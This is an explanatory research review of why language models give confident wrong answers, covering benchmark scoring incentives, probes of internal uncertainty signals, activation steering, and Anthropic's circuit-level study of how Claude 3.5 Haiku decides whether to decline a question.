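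SimpleQA may also make models look more overconfident than they usually are. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the question writers originally selected questions that were difficult for GPT-4. A model whose confidence is accurate on everyday questions could be overconfident on these. Some reference answers are also wrong, according to *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of the documentation for Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests. At a penalty of 9, marking a correct answer as wrong turns +1 into −9. If this happened on 2% of questions, it would lower the average score by 0.2. Marking errors are unlikely to explain the whole result, but they make scores at the highest penalty the least reliable.

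The consistency check raised GPT-5's attempted accuracy in the closed-rubric condition from about 53% to 75%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from about 72% to 87%. Abstaining at random would have left both figures unchanged, so information about many of the errors was available. But the check gets this information by generating a second answer and comparing the two. A model writing a single answer may have no equivalent signal, so the result doesn't show that models register doubt as they answer and ignore it.

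The check also misses errors that the model makes twice. After the check, about 20% of Claude Opus 4.5's closed-rubric answers were still wrong, as were about 9% of Gemini 3 Pro's. These errors are the most likely to reflect poor self-knowledge, since the model repeated the same false answer, or at least judged its two answers to agree. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when told the rule and 0.30 when it also used the check. It would have scored about 0.50 if it had abstained on exactly the questions it got wrong. No real model could do that, because it can't know in advance which guesses will be lucky. But much of the gap may come from the model's limited ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which no scoring rule would remove.

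### Whether leaderboards cause the guessing

If developers choose data and training methods by benchmark scores, they are less likely to keep a method that reduces errors but lowers accuracy. The experiment supports one step in this argument, because the consistency check lowered accuracy on all four models. It doesn't show that any developer has rejected such a method for that reason.

A direct test of whether accuracy grading encourages guessing would be to train two copies of a model, select one by accuracy and the other by a score that penalizes errors, and compare how often each guesses. Kalai and colleagues didn't run this test. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning experiments that reward abstention, but these change the training reward, not how leaderboards score models. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations"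 but say they set the wrong incentives.

Differences between models suggest that leaderboards are only part of the cause. Every developer faces the same popular benchmarks, yet on plain SimpleQA questions Gemini 3 Pro abstained about 1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 about 33% and GPT-5-mini 63%. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Developers can evidently choose to train a more cautious model while accuracy still dominates the rankings. Accuracy-based leaderboards probably penalize that choice, and the experiment gives an idea of the size of the penalty.

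Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, as the article discloses, and scoring that penalizes errors would make the company's GPT-5-mini look better against competing models that guess more. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but the claim that the field should change its main benchmarks would be stronger with evidence from developers who have less to gain.

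### Objections to the incentive argument

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) accept that binary grading encourages models to fabricate answers, but they treat it as one of four sources of hallucination. The others are mathematical limits on what any model can compute or learn, flaws in the training data, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

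One of the proofs by Mohsin and colleagues concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. From this, they infer that any language model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could store the correct answers to those in a table and so have the algorithm that Turing proved impossible.

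The proof allows the model only two replies, that the program halts or that it doesn't. Binary grading creates the same forced choice. Like the broader proof by Xu and colleagues, it doesn't show that a model must answer when it doesn't know. Mohsin and colleagues consider refusal, but count it as a failure of completeness.

Their point about data is harder to answer. Training text can be outdated or contradict itself, and a model may have seen an obsolete fact so often that it gives that fact a high probability. Penalizing errors would then do little, because the model would be confident enough to answer under almost any scoring rule.

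Another objection is that the scoring rule won't matter if web search and larger models bring accuracy close to 100%, because there will be little left to guess. Kalai and colleagues reply that some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, and that accuracy grading would still reward guessing on those. This is right, but it gives less reason to rebuild benchmarks whose questions all have findable answers. The argument matters most for tests that include unanswerable questions or that don't let the model look anything up.

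Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when it is unsure and sees a scoring rule, but still guess when a user simply asks for a date. Open rubrics measure whether a model can adjust its caution on request, but not whether it can judge unprompted that a question about elevator capacity calls for more caution than one about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed-rubric tests with different penalties for different questions could measure this, though they concede that it would be difficult to quantify the harms.

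Their scoring also counts every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, with no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1962, but I'm not sure." Such a reply may be the most useful one an unsure model could give. If a grader treats it as an ordinary answer, the model gets no credit for admitting doubt, and the penalty for wrong answers encourages it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues say that extending the method to hedged answers would be desirable. That would bring it closer to the remedy Yona and colleagues favor.

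## Uncertainty that can be read from a model's internal states

The consistency check caught many errors, but it required a model to answer twice. A model's internal states might also indicate that it is guessing when it answers only once. Researchers have looked for such a signal by asking models to judge their own answers and by examining their activations.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did much to start this work at Anthropic. They had base models with up to 52 billion parameters answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true", which they called P(True), as its confidence. When the prompt included worked examples, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the models' answers overall, and this advantage grew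 with model size. Without examples, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question, so if 20 were right, the model learned to predict about 67%. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. The predictions also changed with context. The model predicted an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Its prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame came before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

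This training adjusted the whole model, so the result shows what models can learn to predict about themselves, which may be more than they represent without it. A probe avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

### How researchers train and test a probe

1. Researchers give the model a set of questions with known answers and save its replies.
2. They compare each reply with the known answer and label it right or wrong.
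3. They choose one layer of the network and one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and record the activations there. Each reply now has its own list of several thousand numbers.
4. They fit a set of weights, one for each number, to predict the labels. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the reply is right.
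5. They run the probe on new questions and calculate its AUROC.

Most probes are kept this simple because a more powerful classifier might itself compute whether an answer is right. A weighted sum can only pick up information that the activations already contain in a fairly direct form.

A probe's AUROC means little without a baseline, such as the probabilities the model assigns to the words it generates. If the probe does no better than those probabilities, it has detected no uncertainty beyond what the output already shows.

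### Questions that a passage cannot answer

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models a passage and a question about it. Many of the passages did not contain the answer, and the models often made one up. The researchers wanted to know whether the models' activations differed when the question was unanswerable, even if the model answered anyway.

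They used three open models with 11, 20 and 30 billion parameters and three sets of questions. For each pairing of model and question set, they trained a probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer's activations at the first token of the reply. They measured success by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a method flags most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others. The table shows the results for the 20-billion-parameter model, Flan-UL2. The last row gives the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

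| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, plain prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Model's replies, prompt with hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Probe, plain prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Flagging every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

With the plain prompt, the model rarely declined to answer, yet the probe could identify most of the questions the model should have declined. The Natural Questions result is less impressive than it appears, because 69% of the test questions were unanswerable, so flagging every question would have scored nearly as well. The probe's lead of more than 20 points on the other two sets is much stronger evidence.

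Telling the model that a question might be unanswerable raised the F1 of its replies by 46 to 70 points. But this hint barely changed the probe's score, which moved by about a point or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Under both prompts, the model's internal states apparently contained information about whether the question was answerable, and the hint mainly changed whether the model acted on it. This is what the incentive explanation predicts. The hint also lowered the models' exact-match accuracy on answerable questions by 7.1% on average.

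The result applies only to questions about a supplied passage, where the model can compare the question with the text. A model asked for an obscure birthday has no text to check. Slobodkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave questions without a passage to later work.

### Where in the answer the signal sits

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on the base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used ten datasets, including TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory. They counted any error as a hallucination, including mistakes in mathematics and reasoning, and left out replies in which the model declined to answer.

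Earlier studies had usually probed the last token of the reply or of the question. Orgad and colleagues probed every token. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. The signal of correctness was strong just after the question, weakened as the model began its sentence, and peaked at the tokens of the answer itself.

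The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA for the two post-trained models. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, and a low logit in the answer suggests uncertainty.

| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, P(True) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
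| Probe at answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe did best in both models when it read the answer tokens, and it did better than asking the model directly. Its lead over the lowest logit was clear for Mistral but small for Llama. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the probe and the lowest token probability in the answer both scored 0.82. The amount of uncertainty that the output doesn't show therefore varies between models. It also varies between tasks. On mathematics problems, the probe for Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.92, while the lowest logit scored 0.71.

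### Right answers that a model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues then had each model answer every question 30 times with some randomness, and used the probe to choose the answer most likely to be right. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral 7B Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once, and the probe chose Blaenavon.

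On TriviaQA questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right answer at least once, its standard answer was right 11% of the time. The probe's choice was right 53% of the time, and a random pick from the 30 answers was right 15% of the time. The model therefore contained information that favored the right answer, even though it usually gave a wrong one.

These questions are a favorable subset, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify them and the right answer had to appear among the 30. Across all the TriviaQA questions, choosing answers with the probe raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 71%, while taking the most common answer raised it to 67%. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the probe's choices were no more accurate than the standard answers. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to diagnose models, not as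 a remedy.

The signal also appears in more recent models. In 2026, van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, looked for it in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each layer contains many attention heads, and each head spreads its own set of weights over the earlier tokens. Van Dijk measured how far each set was from an even spread:

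divergence = log(number of tokens) − entropy of the weights

The divergence ranges from 0 for a head that weights 100 tokens equally to 4.6 for one that puts all its weight on a single token. A probe trained on these divergences reached an AUROC of 0.835 to 0.846 on TriviaQA for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B. Shuffling the labels removed the effect, and simple properties such as answer length predicted little. Other researchers' probe of ordinary activations had scored 0.850 on the same Llama model, so two quite different internal measurements give about the same result.

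These models all have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and van Dijk trained and tested each probe on questions from the same dataset. Probing also requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't repeat the work on the commercial chatbots that most people use.

### Whether a readable signal means the model knows

A probe is trained on labels marking which answers are correct, information the model never had. If the probe succeeds, activations differ between right and wrong answers, but the model might not use that difference. For example, the probe may combine thousands of activations into a total that no later part of the network computes.

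This objection weakens the claim that the model knows it is wrong more than it weakens the incentive explanation. Developers also need an answer key to reward right answers and penalize errors. If a simple probe can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones, training the model on similar labels could in principle teach it to act on the same information.

A more serious worry is that the probe may detect hard questions instead of the model's own ignorance. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models, A and B, that had the same design and 12 billion parameters each but were trained on different text. Among the trivia test questions, 650 were ones that only A got right and 826 were ones that only B got right. If the predictions reflected only difficulty, each model should have been about equally confident on both groups. A's average confidence was 0.46 on the questions only A got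 right and 0.41 on those only B got right. B's average was 0.48 on the questions only B got right and 0.41 on those only A got right. Each model's predictions contained a little information about its own knowledge.

They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. A and B predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863, so A had no advantage in judging itself. B was better than A at predicting B's successes, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Most of the information behind these predictions was also available to the other model, which suggests that it was more about the question than about the state of the model answering it.

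Difficulty can't explain the Blaenavon result, because the probe was choosing between answers to the same question. But judging whether Blaenavon or Caerleon is right requires information about Wales, which a model could have without representing its own uncertainty. Either kind of information would help reduce false statements. However, only the probe, which relied on outside labels, distinguished the two answers, so the result doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge.

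Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, the level expected by chance, but probes that ranked answers backwards also counted as successes. Little of the advantage remained after the researchers subtracted the score achieved by using the lowest logit. Transfer worked best between tasks that use similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. The predictions that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia also transferred poorly to a story-completion task, with an AUROC of only 0.61, though this rose to 0.85 when the training included that task.

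Probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones on one kind of task often do well on that task. The information is therefore present in the model, but in a different form for each skill, as Orgad and colleagues conclude. Yona and colleagues take the probes' poor transfer to other tasks as evidence that this information is often missing from the model, which the results don't fully support. Poor transfer is evidence against a single general signal of doubt that a model could use for any question. If no such signal exists, training a model to admit uncertainty about trivia may do little for its legal or medical answers.

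Results within a single task support Yona and colleagues better. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognize different patterns of error on TriviaQA. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.90 at identifying questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers, but only between 0.59 and 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer. Probes seem to detect inconsistent answers much better than they detect a consistently repeated mistake.

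### Changing the signal to change the answer

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by altering the signal and seeing whether the model's replies change. This is stronger evidence than a probe's score, because altering a signal that the network ignored would not affect its output. Slobodkin and colleagues removed from Flan-UL2's activations the information that a linear probe could use to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The model then declined unanswerable questions less reliably, and its F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Its accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the change did some wider damage, but the model had evidently been using at least part of the signal.

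That experiment made a model worse, but Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used an intervention to reduce confident errors in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They separated the doubt a model expresses from the doubt it has. Verbal uncertainty is how doubtful the wording sounds to another language model, which scores "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" higher than "Bournemouth". To measure the model's actual uncertainty, they used semantic entropy. They sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the answers spread. If ten answers all give the same date, the entropy is 0. If they give ten different dates, it is 2.3.

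The two measures often disagreed. In Llama 3.1 8B, their correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Some of this mismatch is harmless. For example, a model that declines a question every time sounds doubtful, but the entropy is low because its replies all mean the same thing. The mismatch is harmful when the answers vary widely but the wording is confident, and many of these cases were hallucinations.

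To find out how the model controls its wording, Ji and colleagues averaged its activations over questions it answered doubtfully and subtracted the average for questions it answered confidently. Adding the resulting pattern, called a direction, to the model's activations made its wording more doubtful, and subtracting it made the wording more confident. A direction taken from one set of questions also worked on the other sets.

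When a detector flags a likely hallucination, their method adds the direction in proportion to the gap between semantic and verbal uncertainty. It changes nothing if the model already sounds as unsure as it is. The table shows the effect as a percentage of all questions, averaged over three question sets.

| Model | Confident errors, before | Confident errors, after | All errors, after | Right, before | Right, after | Declined, before | Declined, after |
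|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 19.1 | 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 35.4 | 45.3 | 43.4 | 7.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 16.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 64.1 | 62.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |

Before the change, almost all the errors were confident. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points. About two-thirds of that fall came from the model declining more often, and the rest came from wrong answers that now included some doubt. Right answers fell by 2.1 points. On these figures, about three-quarters of the answers the model stopped giving were wrong, compared with 40% of the answers it gave before. The extra abstention was therefore selective, as expected if the model had not been using a useful signal.

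In a control experiment, adding a random pattern of the same strength to the same flagged answers also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors, so the verbal uncertainty direction accounts for only part of the effect. On TriviaQA, confident errors fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with the random pattern and to 19.0% with the direction, so most of the gain there came from disturbing the model at the right moments. The direction mattered much more on the other two datasets. On Natural Questions, for instance, confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with the random pattern and to 26.2% with the direction.

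The main results also depend on measuring semantic entropy by sampling several answers, the same kind of repetition the consistency check uses. Ji and colleagues replaced the measured values with predictions from probes that read only the activations at the end of the question. Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors fell from 32.4% to 26.8% on average, just over half the original reduction. This smaller reduction is the better estimate of what a model could do with information it has before it starts to answer.

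This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a model can be unsure and still sound sure, because changing only the wording brought it closer to the model's actual uncertainty. It doesn't show that the unmodified model compares its wording with its uncertainty, since the researchers supplied the rule that links them. It also doesn't show why the link was weak to begin with, because the researchers didn't vary how the models were rewarded in training. Like the consistency check, the method misses false answers that the model repeats. Ji and colleagues found some of these answers, which have low semantic entropy, so there is little or no gap between wording and uncertainty to correct.

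## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it can answer

Slobodkin and colleagues and Ji and colleagues showed that altering a model's activations can change how often it declines a question, but neither group traced the steps between reading a question and declining it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because they work at Anthropic, they could examine activations that outside researchers can't see.

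### How the researchers trace a decision

Neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate much of Haiku's computation using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at any moment. They label each feature by reading the text that activates it. For a given question, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next word, then discard the minor contributions. The remaining contributions form a graph of the main steps between the question and the reply.

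The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers turn a group of features up or down in Haiku itself and check whether the reply changes as the graph predicts. For example, when Haiku was completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features, and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

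### A famous name and an invented one

The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, plays. Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of him. When they removed the chat format and had Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". A model trained to predict text should guess a plausible sport, so the apology must come from what Haiku learned about acting as an assistant.

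In the graph for the apology, features related to sports push Haiku toward naming a sport, but they are outweighed by a group that the researchers call "can't answer", which pushes it toward apologizing. The "can't answer" features respond to text in which an assistant questions a premise or lacks the information it needs. Features that are active in every chat switch them on directly, so Haiku starts out inclined to decline any question. "Unknown name" features strengthen that tendency, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

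When a question names Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group called "known answer". Both suppress the "can't answer" features, so Haiku can reply "Basketball". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, therefore describes declining as Claude's default behavior. On this account, Haiku declines unless something it recognizes switches the default off, so it doesn't have to detect its own ignorance.

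### Turning the features up and down

The table shows how Haiku's most likely replies changed when researchers altered one group of features at a time, as reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The multiples are relative to the features' ordinary activation, and a negative multiple pushes that activation below zero.

| Person asked about | Change | Most likely replies |
|---|---|---|
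| Batkin | None | Start of an apology, 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, apology 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | Chess 88% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | Start of an apology 54%, basketball 34% |
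| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | Basketball 99% |

Most of these results fit the graph. Raising the "known answer" features made Haiku name a sport for a man who doesn't exist, and raising the "can't answer" features made it apologize more often than it named Jordan's sport. The last row doesn't fit, because raising the "unknown name" features should have made Haiku treat Jordan as unfamiliar, but it kept answering "Basketball" until the changes were strong enough to break the model.

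Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that they needed activations far above those in the original prompts to get interesting effects, and conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name and a wrong answer

The researchers next asked Haiku for the title of a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one, and none of the "known answer" features was active. When the researchers raised those features to five times their ordinary level, Haiku called Batson a researcher who had written several papers but still declined to give a title. At fifteen times, it described him as an American author and invented a book on business ethics called "The Batson Principle".

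Haiku made a similar error without any interference when the researchers asked it for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. This time several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the default. When the researchers pushed these features down far enough, Haiku declined to name a paper.

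Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku recognized Karpathy's name and wrongly guessed that it could name one of his papers. But in one reply they recorded, Haiku corrects itself and names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. So Haiku could name one of his papers, but it gave a wrong answer first. Anthropic's summary describes such errors as cases where Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't describe this example well either.

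### Similar features in other models

Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had reported related features in three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

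They then used sparse autoencoders, which also break activations into a few active features, to look for features that responded to only one of the two groups. The best ones did so across all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The unmodified model declined some of them. When they added the "unknown" feature to its activations, it declined almost all of them, whatever the type of entity. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and altering the model's weights so it could no longer produce the "unknown" feature reduced them greatly. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

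The experiment also gives evidence about when the mechanism forms. The researchers found the features using autoencoders trained on the base model's activations, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Models apparently learn to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and post-training connects that ability to declining to answer. Haiku's guess of "Pickleball" without the chat format fits this explanation.

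The "unknown" feature also affects recall. Adding it made later parts of the network pay less attention to the entity's name, which is how they retrieve facts about it. But when the researchers asked Gemma outright whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, and changing the features shifted its answer only a little.

### Knowing a name and knowing a fact

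Haiku doesn't fit the incentive explanation exactly, because it does use its signal of uncertainty. The features that separate Jordan from Batkin also determine whether it answers. These features are also a problem for the strongest form of the self-knowledge explanation, in which models can't tell what they know at all. But the Karpathy error suggests that the signal tracks whether a name is familiar, and Haiku can recognize a name without being able to recall the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness than a plausible guess based on the name.

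Penalizing errors in training could make the default refusal harder to suppress. Karpathy's name activated the "known answer" features only weakly, so a stricter cut-off would probably have prevented that error, but it would also have stopped Haiku from answering questions it could get right about similarly familiar people. If the signal depends only on the name, a question about Karpathy's field and a request for one of his papers produce the same signal, and no cut-off can allow one and block the other. Asking Haiku many questions about the same person, some within its knowledge and some outside it, would test whether the signal depends only on the name.

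Ferrando and colleagues' method can't settle the question because they labeled whole entities rather than individual facts. An entity counted as known once a model got two facts about it right, even if the model got others wrong. They also found a separate feature, in the chat version of the earlier model Gemma 2B, that comes closer to what is needed. It responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, and its activity just before the reply separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That is far from perfect, but it suggests that a model can represent some doubt about the answer as well as the name.

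Lindsey and colleagues' hallucination study covers only one model and four names, and they chose examples where their method worked. They estimate that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their graphs also don't explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to.

### Tests from 2026

Steering experiments can mislead if they push a feature to levels it never reaches by itself, because the model may then respond in ways that play no part in its normal behavior. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested Ferrando and colleagues' features for this problem. They paired questions about known and unknown entities, copied a feature's value from one question to the other, and measured how much of the normal difference in how often the model declines to answer this reproduced. Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about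 unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the "unknown" value into the known questions makes it decline 15% of them, the feature accounts for a tenth of the difference.

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect in Gemma 2 2B, but abstention rose only when they pushed the "unknown" feature beyond its natural range. Copying in natural values reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference. The test can detect effects at natural values, as it did for a separate direction that controls refusals of instructions.

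They also tested a broader pattern, the average difference between activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this pattern into questions about known entities had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown ones had a weak effect. In Gemma, removing it had the stronger effect. Familiarity therefore seems to influence abstention in both models, but a single feature accounts for little of that influence. The finding does not apply directly to Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features, but it makes their need for large multiples more worrying.

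Detecting an invented name also doesn't guarantee that a model will decline. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones. However, the same direction made the words that begin a refusal less likely. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model gave a probability of about 99% to repeating the start of the name.

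*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a search through 32,768 features for any that mark invented answers. The search found a feature that produces the opening word of refusals, but the strongest features for wrong answers reflected only topic, phrasing and format. We would expect this if hallucinations occur when a model fails to refuse, as in Haiku. However, the features came from the base model, so the search could have missed something that post-training added.

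*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast with Haiku. The researchers gave answerable and unanswerable questions to ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3. For each question, they compared the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention, and measured how much each part of the network contributed to the difference. Contributions toward answering built up through about the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. Contributions toward abstaining came later and were often too weak to outweigh them, and the models still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

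These models seem to answer by default unless something stops them, whereas Haiku declines by default. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because Haiku's sports features also promoted an answer about Batkin before the "can't answer" features outweighed them. The studies also used different methods and questions. Nguyen and colleagues' unanswerable questions either have no definite answer or come with a passage that lacks the necessary information, and neither kind depends on recognizing a name.

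Nguyen and colleagues also amplified the parts of the network that favor abstaining. With moderate amplification, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions instead of 29.6%, but they wrongly declined 41.5% of answerable ones instead of 32.0%. A small classifier that read each part's contribution cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7% and raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points. The models therefore contained information about which questions were unanswerable that they didn't fully use when deciding whether to answer. The incentive explanation predicts this, although the classifier had labeled examples to learn from. The study doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't explain errors like the one about Karpathy.

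## Confident errors and the limits of a model's self-knowledge

Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with a paper he didn't write and then, in one reply, named a paper that he did. Whether the model had a right answer available and how sure it was of the wrong one are separate questions, and the remedy depends on both. A developer can train a model to hold back answers it doubts, and can sometimes help it retrieve a fact it has stored. But rewarding a model for admitting doubt won't help if it is sure of a falsehood.

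### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into four types by knowledge (whether the model has the correct answer) and certainty (how sure it is of the wrong answer it gives).

| | Sure of the wrong answer | Unsure of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

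The cell names describe the model's state rather than its wording. The researchers count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so a model in the "informed hedging" cell may still state its wrong answer as fact.

To measure knowledge, they had three open models answer questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory. Each model answered each question six times, once taking the most probable words and five times with some randomness. They classed a fact as known to a model if all six answers were right and unknown if none was, and set aside the few questions in between.

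They then put different introductions before the questions, trying to make each model get its known facts wrong. Some described a struggling student who only needed to pass a test, while others resembled ordinary requests for help or asked for strict accuracy. After an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The table shows how often the models got known facts wrong after the ordinary requests. The last column is estimated from the others, assuming that a model keeps failing the questions it never got right.

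| Model | Question set | Known | Unknown | Known facts missed | Share of all errors that concern known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 30.6% | 5.2% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 29.1% | 3.7% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 60.1% | 7.1% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 31.8% | 4.9% | 9% |
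| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 64.2% | 9.2% | 4% |

On this measure, about nine errors in ten concern facts that the model could not produce in six attempts. Six failures don't prove that a fact is missing, so Simhi and colleagues tested their classification by steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers, then added it to the activations while the model answered. Steering supplies no outside information, so it should help only if the model has stored the fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of those on unknown ones. The two groups differ, although the model may have stored some of the "unknown" facts.

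They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which Ji and colleagues also used. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a set with equal numbers of each. An error counts as certain if it falls on the confident side of that cut-off, so a well-chosen confidence threshold would not filter it out.

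Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were certain in this sense, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. For Mistral 7B, the share was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions by token probability, and 11.2% and 20.0% by semantic entropy. Combined with the table, these figures mean that confident errors about known facts make up about 1–2% of all Mistral's errors. The certainty figures don't cover errors on unknown facts, so they don't show how many of the remaining errors are also confident.

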